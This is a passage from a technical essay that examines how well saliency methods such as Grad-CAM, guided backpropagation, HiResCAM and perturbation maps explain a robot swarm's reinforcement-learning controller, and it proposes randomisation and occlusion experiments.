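The last row shows why looking at the pictures is not enough. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Yet the rank correlation between the old and new maps, which measures how similarly they rank the pixels by importance, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the map values. Multiplying an image by random numbers leaves its black areas black, so a viewer can still recognise the bird.

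Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, although it did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten zero. The Grad-CAM maps changed and became more disconnected.

The methods that failed produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no network. The same researchers suggest why with a small calculation for a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but different at an edge, so edges stand out even when the filters are random.

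This is a concern for the swarm study because the heat maps for reward setting A mainly marked boundaries between objects, especially between landmark and sky, which an edge detector would also mark. Grad-CAM's success on classifiers is some evidence that the swarm maps are not merely edge maps, but it doesn't rule this out, since nobody has reported the result for this controller.

Grad-CAM's success also depended on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness in two images. For Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed, so its maps before and after randomisation were structurally quite similar. This is possibly because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, which makes all its maps smooth, and that smoothness may raise their SSIM scores.

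### Why some methods redraw the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Weili Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out why guided backpropagation and the original deconvnet produce such clear pictures. They conclude that both methods partly recover the input image, largely regardless of which output the picture is supposed to explain. (Weili Nie is a different person from Xiaotong Nie, who wrote the swarm thesis.)

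The two methods are close relatives of the ordinary gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) had already shown that the deconvnet and the gradient perform the same calculation except at rectified units. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the gradient blocks a signal if the unit was inactive on the way up. The deconvnet blocks it if the signal itself is negative on the way down, and guided backpropagation applies both rules. Three units are enough to show the difference:

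| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the way up | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Signal on the way down | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient passes back | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Deconvnet passes back | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation passes back | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a network has four random filters and receives an image patch of two pixels, with values 1 and 0. The filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their responses to the patch are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so only the first two are active. The average of those two filters is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. Random filters that respond to a patch resemble it on average, because a filter responds only if it partly matches the patch.

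During the backward pass, each active filter adds a copy of its weights to the picture, multiplied by the signal from the output. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals, so with enough filters the copies add up to a multiple of the patch, whichever output the signal came from. The gradient also keeps negative signals, so in a random network the copies largely cancel and leave noise.

For the recovery to work, the method has to rectify the signal as it passes back through the network. The filters also have to be small, because the number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each. Weili Nie and colleagues compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, in which every hidden unit receives the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a reduced image, a fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

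The deconvnet also needs max pooling to record which filters were active. Without it, all four filters in the example count equally and sum to (0, 0). With pooling, the recorded positions mostly belong to active units, so the deconvnet behaves much like guided backpropagation. Xiaotong Nie describes the swarm controller as having strided convolutions and no pooling, so the original deconvnet would probably produce noise if applied to an untrained version of it.

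Guided backpropagation recovers less of the image from a trained network. In a trained VGG-16 classifier, the convolutional filters had learned to ignore some kinds of patch, and those patches disappeared from the picture. Weili Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights layer by layer and found that guided backpropagation removed more of the image as more convolutional layers received trained weights. Using trained instead of random weights in the fully connected layers made almost no difference.

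They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the classifier mistook it for a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two pictures stayed almost the same. Guided backpropagation can therefore show something about what the convolutional layers have learned to detect, but it is much less able to explain a decision made in the layers above them. In the swarm controller, the robot's destination enters the network only in those upper layers.

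### Why the theory does not carry over to a trained decoder

The swarm's decoder uses its own filters to work forward from the feature maps, rather than sending a signal back through the controller's filters. Weili Nie and colleagues proved that some methods meant to explain an output instead recover the image. The decoder is trained to recover the image, so their proof does not affect the doubts about it.

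The decoder's result in the randomisation test can be predicted without running it. Replacing all the weights in the swarm controller's fully connected layers with random values would leave the feature maps unchanged, and the decoder receives only those maps. It would therefore reconstruct an identical image from any given pair of camera frames, even though the robots could no longer steer.

Randomising the convolutional layers would ruin the picture, but this is also weak evidence, because the decoder was trained on one particular set of features and would fail on any other. The same would happen with an autoencoder that had never controlled a robot. The swarm's reconstructions depend on what the convolutional layers learned from both the reward and the reconstruction loss, but not on what the last two layers learned, which is how to turn features, distances and a destination into a choice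 of action. The textures from the setting λ = 1.0 cannot serve as the random comparison, because the decoder was untrained in that setting.

### What averaging does to a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM's gradients do pass through the fully connected layers, so its maps normally change when the weights in those layers change. Whether the maps are correct is another matter. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced a fault to the step that averages the gradients within each feature map. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies every cell's value by that cell's own gradient and adds the results across the feature maps:

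HiResCAM(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ [∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)] · *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The earlier example with two feature maps shows the difference. A slash again separates the upper and lower rows.

| | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0, 0 / 0, 3 | 2, 0 / 0, 0 | |
| Gradients | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 2, 2 / 2, 2 | |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient × values | 0, 0 / 0, 3 | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 4, 0 / 0, 3 |
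| HiResCAM: each gradient × its value | 0, 0 / 0, 0 | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 4, 0 / 0, 0 |

The 3 at the lower right disappears because it came from a gradient of 4 in the opposite corner, where the feature map was empty.

Averaging can also hide the most important feature, and this is likely in steering tasks. The Q-value for turning left should rise when a landmark is on the left and fall when it is on the right. Suppose the landmark feature has values of 3 and 0 in the left and right halves of the image, with gradients of 2 and −2. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the whole feature map a weight of zero and the landmark does not appear in the picture. HiResCAM gives 6 and 0 for the two halves. Rosynski and colleagues suspected that averaging might explain why their Grad-CAM maps showed no visible relationship to the agent's action, and this kind of cancellation would have that effect.

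Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the convolutions. To compute an output, such a network multiplies each feature value by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The gradient at each cell is the weight, so HiResCAM shows the products that the network adds up. Grad-CAM is exact only for the narrower design that class activation mapping requires, where averaging the gradients doesn't change them.

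Grad-CAM and HiResCAM often disagreed noticeably on photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection. Grad-CAM's patches tended to be larger and smoother. In one photograph, Grad-CAM marked only a potted plant, which suggested that the network had recognised the plant without using its surroundings, but HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had also contributed.

The swarm controller has two fully connected layers, so neither guarantee covers it. The hidden units between them cause the difficulty. Suppose one rectified unit calculates max(0, *a* − *b*), where *a* comes from the landmark and *b* from a robot in the way, and the Q-value for driving ahead equals the unit's output. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the output and its gradients with respect to *a* and *b* are all zero, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would both be blank. Yet the Q-value is low because of the robot in the way, and it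 would rise to 1 if that robot left.

HiResCAM would still be an improvement. If the hidden layer consists of rectified units, the Q-value for any one observation is a weighted sum over the active units, and HiResCAM correctly divides up the camera's share of that sum. Anyone with the trained controller could recompute the swarm maps this way, using the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM.

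### Heat where the network has no input

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use part of its image and checked whether Grad-CAM marked that part. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, which left final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, the same size as the swarm controller's. They then trained the network on ImageNet with all the weights between the bottom nine rows of cells and the first fully connected layer kept at zero.

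Cells in the top five rows still receive some information from lower down, because their patches of the image are large. But the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, could not affect the output. The correct label was still among the network's five highest-scoring labels for 87.0 per cent of images (its top-5 accuracy).

The test images had one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the strip the network could not use. Grad-CAM and several of its variants highlighted much of the lower part. This again happens because each feature map gets one weight for the whole image. Suppose a filter responds to fur. If fur in the upper half raises the score for "dog", the filter's map gets a positive weight, and fur in the lower half is highlighted too. HiResCAM would not highlight the fur there, because the gradients in that region are zero.

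The study also contains a theorem about a simpler network that has random weights and cannot use the lower half of its image. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the lower half. This is not very surprising, because the weighted sum at a cell in a random network is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM's last step replaces negative sums with zero, so the average has to be positive. The trained network is better evidence, because Grad-CAM still showed heat in the strip it could not use after it had been trained to a respectable accuracy.

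For the swarm, the result matters most under reward setting C, where the heat maps marked the lower part of the image. Xiaotong Nie inferred that the controller uses this area to avoid collisions. This may be right, since ordinary training does not cut off the lower rows. But if the controller used a filter for robot bodies only near the middle of the image, where it helps with steering, Grad-CAM would also mark robot bodies at the bottom, and the heat map would look like evidence of collision avoidance.

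Grad-CAM can pass the randomisation test and still mark areas that a network cannot use, because the test only measures whether a map changes with the weights. When the weights change, Grad-CAM mixes the same feature maps in new proportions. This changes the picture, but neither version is necessarily correct.

### Objections to the randomisation test

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the test as necessary for even the simplest explanation method. Passing is not sufficient, however. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would pass perfectly, because no two of its pictures would be alike. The test is therefore a poor way to rank methods that pass.

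Noise can also help a real method pass a randomisation test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation. It also suggested that random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change mainly because of this noise, and the change would not show that the original map was accurate.

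Failing the test is not always conclusive either. A random network's output may depend on the edges of a large landmark. If the trained network uses the same edges, faithful maps of the two networks should look alike. This explanation is plausible for a single image, but it becomes implausible if the maps agree across hundreds of different scenes and many sets of random weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the images used. Its modified tests use images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. One network learned to name a digit in the image and another to name a shape. The maps highlighted the object that mattered to each network and differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed, so according to the study, these tests give no reason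 to prefer either.

In a typical photograph, the object that determines the label is also the most prominent, so a method that merely redraws the image can produce a picture similar to that of a method that finds the relevant object. This is a serious objection to rejecting guided backpropagation outright. Images with several objects make it possible to tell the two kinds of method apart. The swarm's camera frames are often of this kind, since a landmark, an obstacle and other robots may all be in view.

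Rosynski and colleagues reject the edge-detector interpretation for Atari agents. In their 2020 experiments, guided backpropagation gave the most stable pictures, and the contrast between positive and negative gradients was stronger in better-trained agents. This is compatible with Weili Nie and colleagues, who also found that trained convolutional layers change the picture. Stronger evidence comes from two branches of one network, whose pictures differed enough to reveal which branch contained programming errors. Guided backpropagation must have been sensitive to something above the convolutional layers in that case, though a badly connected layer is a much cruder difference than one between two learned policies.

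The test is still worth running, but these objections mean that an experimenter should use scenes with several objects, compare the maps with suitable baselines and avoid relying on one similarity score.

### A test for the swarm controller

Xiaotong Nie cites a 2018 companion paper by Adebayo and others in the thesis, and notes that saliency methods "seem to provide accurate saliency maps even for networks with unpredictable weights". If a map can look accurate when the weights are random, looking accurate is not good evidence that it reflects what the network learned. But the chapter on the swarm reports no randomisation test. The maps differed between the three reward settings, which suggests some dependence on learning, but each swarm also encountered different scenes.

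The missing test needs only the trained controller and recorded observations:

1. Record about 1,000 observations from episodes not used in training, including the infrared distances and the destination. Choose scenes in which at least two kinds of object are visible.
2. For each observation, make a Grad-CAM map for the action that the trained controller prefers. Keep the original grid of 14 by 14 values, because enlarging it could inflate the similarity scores.
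3. Randomise the output layer, then the hidden layer, then the convolutional layers from the last to the first. After each stage, make new maps for the same observations and the same actions.
4. Repeat the process with about 20 sets of random weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes shuffling a layer's trained weights, which keeps their overall size and so rules out one trivial reason for a change.
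5. At each stage, calculate the rank correlation with the original maps, and the share of heat that falls on landmarks, LEDs, obstacles and background.

With five layers and 20 sets of weights, this makes 100,000 maps for each way of randomising, which is manageable for such a small network.

The first two stages of randomisation change only the two fully connected layers. The feature maps stay intact, so Grad-CAM can still put heat only where some of them are active. The right baseline is therefore a map of feature activity, made by adding the 32 feature maps with equal weights. The output of a simple edge detector, reduced to the same grid, would be another. If the trained controller's map puts no more heat on landmarks than these baselines and the randomised controllers' maps do, the bright landmarks in setting A are not evidence that the controller steers by them.

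The reconstruction loss makes one more control necessary. An experimenter could train a network with λ = 0 on camera images recorded from the finished swarm. Its convolutional layers would learn to preserve the image, while its fully connected layers would keep their random starting weights. If its Grad-CAM maps also marked the edges of landmarks, the marks in the original maps could result from learning to reconstruct images, without any learning about rewards.

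The experimenter could use the method of Taimeskhanov and colleagues to test whether the maps are correct as well as sensitive to learning. Zeroing all the weights from the bottom five rows of the grid to the hidden layer would prevent the lowest 42 rows of pixels from affecting any Q-value. The altered controller might drive badly, but a faithful map of it would have no heat in those five rows. Any heat that Grad-CAM still put there would be a measurable error and would show how far to trust the bright lower part of the image under setting C.

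## Does changing the highlighted region change what the agent does?

Changing the camera image is a more direct test of what the robots respond to than randomising the network's weights, which shows whether a picture depends on what the network learned. In the last of the three swarm experiments, Xiaotong Nie covered part of the image with a grey square during the round-trip task and counted how often the robots still reached their destinations.

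### The grey-square test

The square measured 64 by 64 pixels, a quarter of the image. Nie ran one trained controller for 30 episodes without the square and 30 with it in each of five positions.

| Covered part | Median arrivals | Lowest to highest | Loss in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 79 to 117 | – |
| Lower right | 76.5 | 46 to 97 | 22% |
| Lower left | 63.5 | 48 to 77 | 35% |
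| Upper right | 59 | 46 to 80 | 39% |
| Upper left | 32 | 23 to 41 | 67% |
| Centre | 26 | 18 to 34 | 73% |

The two largest losses are not chance. Even the worst uncovered episode in the table had 79 arrivals, and the best episode with the upper left covered had 41. (Nie left two abnormal episodes out of the uncovered range.)

Nie attributes the pattern to how this swarm moves. Most robots follow those in front and circle anticlockwise, so their destination is always ahead on the left. The landmark appears in the upper left of sample camera images, and Nie infers that the upper left and the centre are the important regions for this controller.

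The camera's geometry fits this explanation fairly well. The image spans 90 degrees vertically, so if the camera is level, a landmark 6 metres high and 20 metres away reaches at most 19 pixels above the middle row. At that distance, a landmark on the left falls in the lowest third of the upper left square, and one nearly straight ahead falls in the centre square.

But robots ahead also appear near the middle of the image. If the robots mainly follow each other, covering the centre should reduce performance just as much, so the largest loss in the table isn't evidence for the landmark over the LEDs. The explanation also doesn't account for the upper right, where covering the image reduced performance slightly more than in the lower left, although the landmark is supposed to be on the other side. Nie also came up with the explanation after seeing the results. It can be tested, though. A controller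 that circles clockwise should lose most when the square covers the upper right, and the simulator could count how many landmark pixels each square hides.

The losses also cannot be read as shares of the controller's performance. The four corner squares cover the whole image without overlapping, yet their losses add up to 163 per cent. If each corner contributed a separate part of the 97.5 arrivals, the total could not exceed 100. The robots evidently need several parts of the image at once, perhaps the landmark to steer by and the floor ahead to avoid collisions, and may fail to arrive if they lose either.

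### Importance and robustness

Nie concludes from the same arrival counts that a region is important if covering it reduces arrivals, and that the experiment evaluates the controller's fault tolerance. It is better suited to measuring fault tolerance, because a real fault such as dirt on a lens would also give the controller unfamiliar images. The experiment shows that this swarm loses about a fifth of its arrivals when the lower right of the camera is blocked.

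Even so, fault tolerance in a swarm usually means that other robots take over when some fail. All 36 robots use the same controller, and if the square covered every camera, no robot with a clear view was left to take over. One could test the swarm's redundancy by covering the cameras of five robots and counting the arrivals of the other 31.

As a measure of importance, the count has more serious problems. A grey square removes information but also adds some. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) points out that a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that it is looking at something grey, such as an elephant. Similarly, the swarm controller might respond to a large grey patch as if it were a wall. The square also has edges, which convolutional filters readily detect. A corner square adds two edges to the image, totalling 128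 pixels, while the centre square adds four, totalling 256, so part of the extra damage from covering the centre may come from the square itself.

Errors also accumulate over an episode. Suppose a square changes the robot's action in only 2 per cent of time steps. A trip of 200 steps then contains about four changed actions, and one of them may send the robot behind an obstacle. From then on its camera shows different scenes, even in the part of the image that the square doesn't cover, so the episodes with and without the square no longer involve the same situations. The number of arrivals can also hide a large effect on the policy. A robot might take a different action in half of its steps and still arrive on time, because it corrects itself or because several routes are equally good.

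### The squares and the heat maps

The controller in the grey-square test had the same listed rewards as setting A, whose Grad-CAM maps marked boundaries between objects, especially between landmark and sky. The two results roughly agree, because the landmark-sky boundary lies in the upper half of the image and covering an upper corner reduced performance more than covering the corner below it. But they may come from different controllers, since one swarm circled clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

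Even with a single controller, hiding squares of this size could not confirm that edges matter. Each square hides the landmark's edge, its coloured surface, any robots in front of it and the sky above, so arrivals would fall whether the controller used the edge, the colour or an LED. A square also covers about 49 of the heat map's 196 cells, so the test misses nearly all the detail in the map. With five squares, a meaningless map would highlight the most damaging one by chance a fifth of the time.

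An experimenter could test whether the robot relies on the highlighted edges by first drawing only the landmark's yellow outline, with the inside filled in the colour of the sky, and then drawing the yellow surface so that it fades gradually into the sky. If the robot relies on the edges, it should steer normally with the outline and poorly with the blurred landmark.

### Value and choice

A region can also have a large effect on the Q-values without affecting what the robot does. Suppose the Q-values for turning left and driving ahead are 10 and 9, and are simple sums over parts of the image:

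| Part of the image | Turn left | Drive ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fellow robot's LED | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Q-value | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Removing the landmark lowers the Q-values for turning left and driving ahead from (10, 9) to (5, 4), and the robot still turns left. Removing the LED makes them (8, 8), so the robot no longer prefers left. A faithful map of either Q-value would show the landmark more than twice as bright as the LED. Both maps would be right about the Q-values, but a viewer would be wrong to take them as explanations of the left turn, because the preference for left depends on the LED.

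This is likely to be common in the swarm, because an action lasts only one time step. Suppose a robot is 14 steps from a destination worth a reward of 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. Leaving other rewards aside, driving on is worth 5 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 2.44. Stopping for one step before driving on is worth about 2.32, because the robot arrives one step later. About 95 per cent of the higher Q-value is therefore shared by both actions and reflects how good the robot's situation is. A Grad-CAM map of that Q-value will largely reflect the situation too, rather than the choice between the actions.

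A simple remedy is to make the map for a difference between two Q-values, such as Q(turn left) − Q(drive ahead). Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, and the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so whatever supports both actions equally cancels out. Grad-CAM's last step sets negative values to zero, but here they mark what favours driving ahead, so they should appear in a second colour instead. The fault that comes from averaging gradients would remain, so HiResCAM would be the better starting point.

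Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, correct for the same problem in maps made by changing the input. Their main example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish makes a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic. But removing it makes White's position much worse whatever the next move is, so older methods mark it as important. Their method, SARFA, scores each feature in four steps:

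1. Remove the feature, for example by taking a piece off the board, and calculate all the Q-values again.
2. Turn both sets of Q-values into shares with the softmax function, and calculate how far the chosen action's share falls. Call this fall Δ*p*.
3. Leave out the chosen action, calculate the shares of the remaining actions before and after, and measure how much they differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero if they are identical. Convert it to *K* = 1/(1 + *D*).
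4. Combine the two numbers as a harmonic mean, 2*K*Δ*p*/(*K* + Δ*p*), which is low if either of them is low.

In the table above, removing the landmark leaves the share of turning left at 0.73, so Δ*p* and the landmark's score are both zero. Removing the LED lowers the share to 0.50. There is only one other action, so *K* is 1 and the LED scores 0.38.

The third step is more debatable. It is meant to ignore features that matter only to other actions, but sometimes such a feature is the reason for the choice. Suppose a robot drives ahead because an obstacle blocks the way to the right, with Q-values of 10 for ahead, 9 for left and 6 for right. Without the obstacle, the value of turning right would be 12, and the robot would turn right. Yet the third step cuts the obstacle's score from 0.76 to 0.37, because removing the obstacle changes how left and right compare. A map of Q(ahead) − Q(right)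 would show the obstacle without this reduction. SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would double the optimal Q-values and leave the best actions unchanged, but it would change the softmax shares.

Puri and colleagues asked forty chess players to solve fifteen puzzles, with or without a map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
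| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Change in policy and value (Greydanus and colleagues' method) | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Change in the chosen action's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

They write that the maps in the last row were marginally better than no map, but their own figures contradict this. Two of the three kinds of map made players worse at the puzzles, so a map that measures the wrong thing can hurt performance. However, the study measures whether a map helps people find a good move. Stockfish could have chosen the move for other reasons, and a map that showed those reasons faithfully might not help anyone. The same limitation applies to a second test, which compared the maps with the pieces three strong players marked as important.

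### Perturbation maps and a benchmark

The grey-square test produces five numbers for a whole controller. A perturbation map applies the same idea to many small areas of a single frame. To avoid the problem with grey squares, Greydanus and colleagues blur each area instead. If *I* is the frame, *A* a blurred copy of it, and *M* a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

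*I′* = *I* · (1 − *M*) + *A* · *M*

The score for that point is half the sum of the squared changes in the network's action scores. They calculate it at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the resulting map. They make a second map the same way from changes in the network's estimate of future reward.

Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain without adding a foreign object. In a swarm robot's camera image, though, a blurred yellow LED would still be a yellow smear. A saliency map made by blurring could therefore show that the LED's exact position matters without showing that its colour matters too. Blurring also doesn't change an area of uniform colour, so the middle of a large landmark would look unimportant even if the controller relied on it.

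Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents whose reasons for acting they already knew. They added a row of hint pixels at the top of the screen that showed the move a strong player would make, and trained agents to copy that player. Control agents received random hints. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but the maps made the difference clear in all three games. This is better evidence than a sensible-looking map, because the researchers knew beforehand what the map should highlight. It is an easy case, however, since one small area of the screen contained all the information needed to choose the move.

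The formula also counts score changes that don't affect the agent's choice. If the scores for two actions fall from (10, 9) to (5, 4), the map shows a large effect, (5² + 5²)/2 = 25, although the probabilities of the two actions haven't changed.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five such methods on deep Q-networks trained for four games, using 1,000 frames from each. Most methods passed the first test, parameter randomisation, but the blur maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which most directly influences the action. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, while scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, made the maps far more sensitive to the weights. The weakness therefore came from the scoring formula rather than the blur.

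Their main test resembles the insertion test that Maruyama and colleagues used. It uncovers a fully hidden frame 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, and tracks the network's output for its original action. The area under that curve is the score, so higher is better. The researchers measured the Q-value and, separately, the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the situation as a whole. They hid the pixels either with black or with random noise. These are the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man:

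| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE (many random masks) | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

When the hidden pixels were black, covering squares of the image worked best for the Q-value and SARFA worked best for the advantage. Explaining the agent's value estimate and explaining its choice of action are thus different tasks in practice as well as in theory. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the game's score display, while every other method regularly did, presumably because the score is more useful for judging how well the game is going than for choosing the next move.

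The same black-square map did worse than a random one when the test used noise instead of black. New maps made with grey squares scored 2.98 for the Q-value in the noise test, but only about the same as a random map in the black test. The swarm experiment used one colour of square, so its order of the five regions might also change if the square were black, blurred or filled with noise. Repeating the test with each of these would be easy.

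The benchmark has weaknesses. The scores vary widely between frames (the 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2), and the researchers tuned each method's settings to do well on this same test. In the original comparison's results for the advantage with noise, a random map beat every method in two games. An image that is mostly noise is also very different from the images the network was trained on, so the network may use different features to recover from it than it uses in normal play.

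### Grad-CAM in a deletion test

*Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Helmboldt (2022), included Grad-CAM, which Huber and colleagues did not. Helmboldt measured the score over whole games, much as Nie counted arrivals over whole episodes. At every step of Breakout, Helmboldt's program made a map, blackened the highest-ranked pixels and let the agent act on the altered frames. Helmboldt raised the share of blackened pixels from 0 to 10 per cent and noted the share at which the agent's reward first fell to 5 per cent of its normal level. The test included two deep Q-networks, a weak one that averaged 38 points and a strong one that averaged 380.

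| Method | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Grad-CAM | not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | not reached | not reached |

Blackening about 35 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame was enough to ruin the strong agent's game when the pixels were selected by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the network layer by layer. Those pixels were mainly the ball. With Grad-CAM, it took about 190 pixels, in large patches that sometimes included the ball or the paddle. For the weak agent, the pixels blackened using Grad-CAM were all in a strip along the top of the screen, and the reward varied between 32 and 200 per cent of normal with no downward trend.

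For the strong agent, Grad-CAM highlighted roughly the right area but not the object, as expected from its coarse grid. The failure on the weak agent is more worrying, since designers most need an explanation when a controller works badly. Helmboldt played only one game for each level of deletion, though, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The colour problem also affects Breakout. The game's background is black, so blackening an empty area changes nothing, and Helmboldt reports that SmoothGrad mostly marked empty areas. RISE and another perturbation method marked bricks far from the ball. Blackening those bricks also ruined the agents' play, although the ball and paddle stayed visible. Helmboldt concludes that the agents used the bricks as reference points. They may have, but a wall with a patch missing may also have confused them because they had rarely seen one. Blackening random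 patches of the same size would help separate these explanations.

### Shapley values and missing inputs

Whatever the square's colour, the controller has to act on a picture that no camera would take. Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP explanations for He and colleagues' drone, are a more principled way to treat a missing input. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the result improves when that player joins, over every order in which the players could join.

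*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, and no party can do so alone. All three therefore get a Shapley value of one third, even though one has far fewer seats than the others.

Shapley values solve a problem that covering one region at a time cannot. If a robot can find its way by either the landmark or a companion's LED, hiding just one does no harm, so both look unimportant. Their Shapley values are one half each, because whichever cue is added first makes the trip possible and the other then adds nothing. If the robot needs both cues, each again gets one half, whereas hiding one at a time would make each seem responsible for the whole result. Shapley values always add up to the total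 difference between having every input and having none, so they could not produce losses of 163 per cent.

Nie's test could be extended to all 16 combinations of the four corner squares, from a clear image to a completely covered one. Running 30 episodes of each would take 480 episodes, compared with 180 in the original test.

Counting combinations doesn't fix the unfamiliar images. For that, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define what an agent would do without a feature by averaging over situations that really occur. If *C* is the set of features that remain and *s*_C their values, the probability of action *a* becomes

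π_C(*a* | *s*) = Σ over *s′* of *p*(*s′* | *s*_C) · π(*a* | *s′*)

Here *p*(*s′* | *s*_C) is the probability that the agent is in situation *s′*, given what it can still observe. To remove the upper left corner of a camera image, one would collect the images that match the original everywhere else and see what the controller does in each. If it turns left in 70 per cent of them, its probability of turning left without that corner is 0.7. If it turns left in the original image, seeing the corner raises that probability from 0.7 to 1.

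Beechey and colleagues also distinguish three things to explain, which earlier work often confused: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and the agent's prediction of the outcome. Grad-CAM on a Q-value concerns the prediction, while the arrivals in Nie's work concern the outcome.

An example from the 2023 paper shows that a feature can change an agent's predicted value without changing its action. In a small grid world, moving north is the best action in all four squares, so the agent can choose it without using its position. The Q-value of moving north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. Without position information, the prediction for an agent in a lower square would be 8.5. Adding its row lowers the prediction to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5, although it doesn't affect the action or the result.

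In the other example, a driver turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise, but both routes are equally short, so the sign determines the driver's behaviour without affecting the outcome. Similarly, an object in the lower right corner might determine on which side a swarm robot passes its neighbour. If both sides are equally fast, covering that corner would change many actions without reducing the number of arrivals.

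This is difficult in practice because two camera images almost never match exactly outside one corner. The number of combinations also doubles with every added feature, which rules out treating each pixel separately. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers how to estimate these values without calculating every combination. For the swarm, it would make sense to replace pixels with five features: the landmark, the obstacles, the LEDs, the infrared distances and the destination. That gives only 32 combinations.

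Averaging over real situations also gives credit to anything correlated with what matters. If companions ahead usually appear together with a landmark on the left, seeing the companions makes the landmark more likely, so they can receive credit even if the network ignores them. Filling in the missing part independently avoids this problem but brings back impossible images. *BXRL* (2026) adds that the version for outcomes can give zero credit to a feature that is central to how the environment works, if the agent doesn't need to observe it to decide well. For instance, the orange obstacles affect every trip, but their pixels would get no credit if the robots could steer just as well without seeing them.

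### An experiment that would settle the question

A simulator avoids this dilemma because it can draw a proper image of a changed scene. An experimenter could extend the earlier LED test to landmarks, using about 1,000 saved moments from normal episodes. In each moment, the robot should see its landmark and a companion with the same destination, both on the same side. The companion should be more than a metre away, so that the infrared distances stay the same. The simulator would redraw both input frames for each moment three times, once with the landmark in the other landmark's colour, once with the companion's LED in the other colour, and once with both changes. The table shows what would happen to the robot's turn towards that side under three simple explanations.

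| Change | Robot steers by the landmark | Robot follows companions | Either cue is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark recoloured | turn disappears | turn remains | turn remains |
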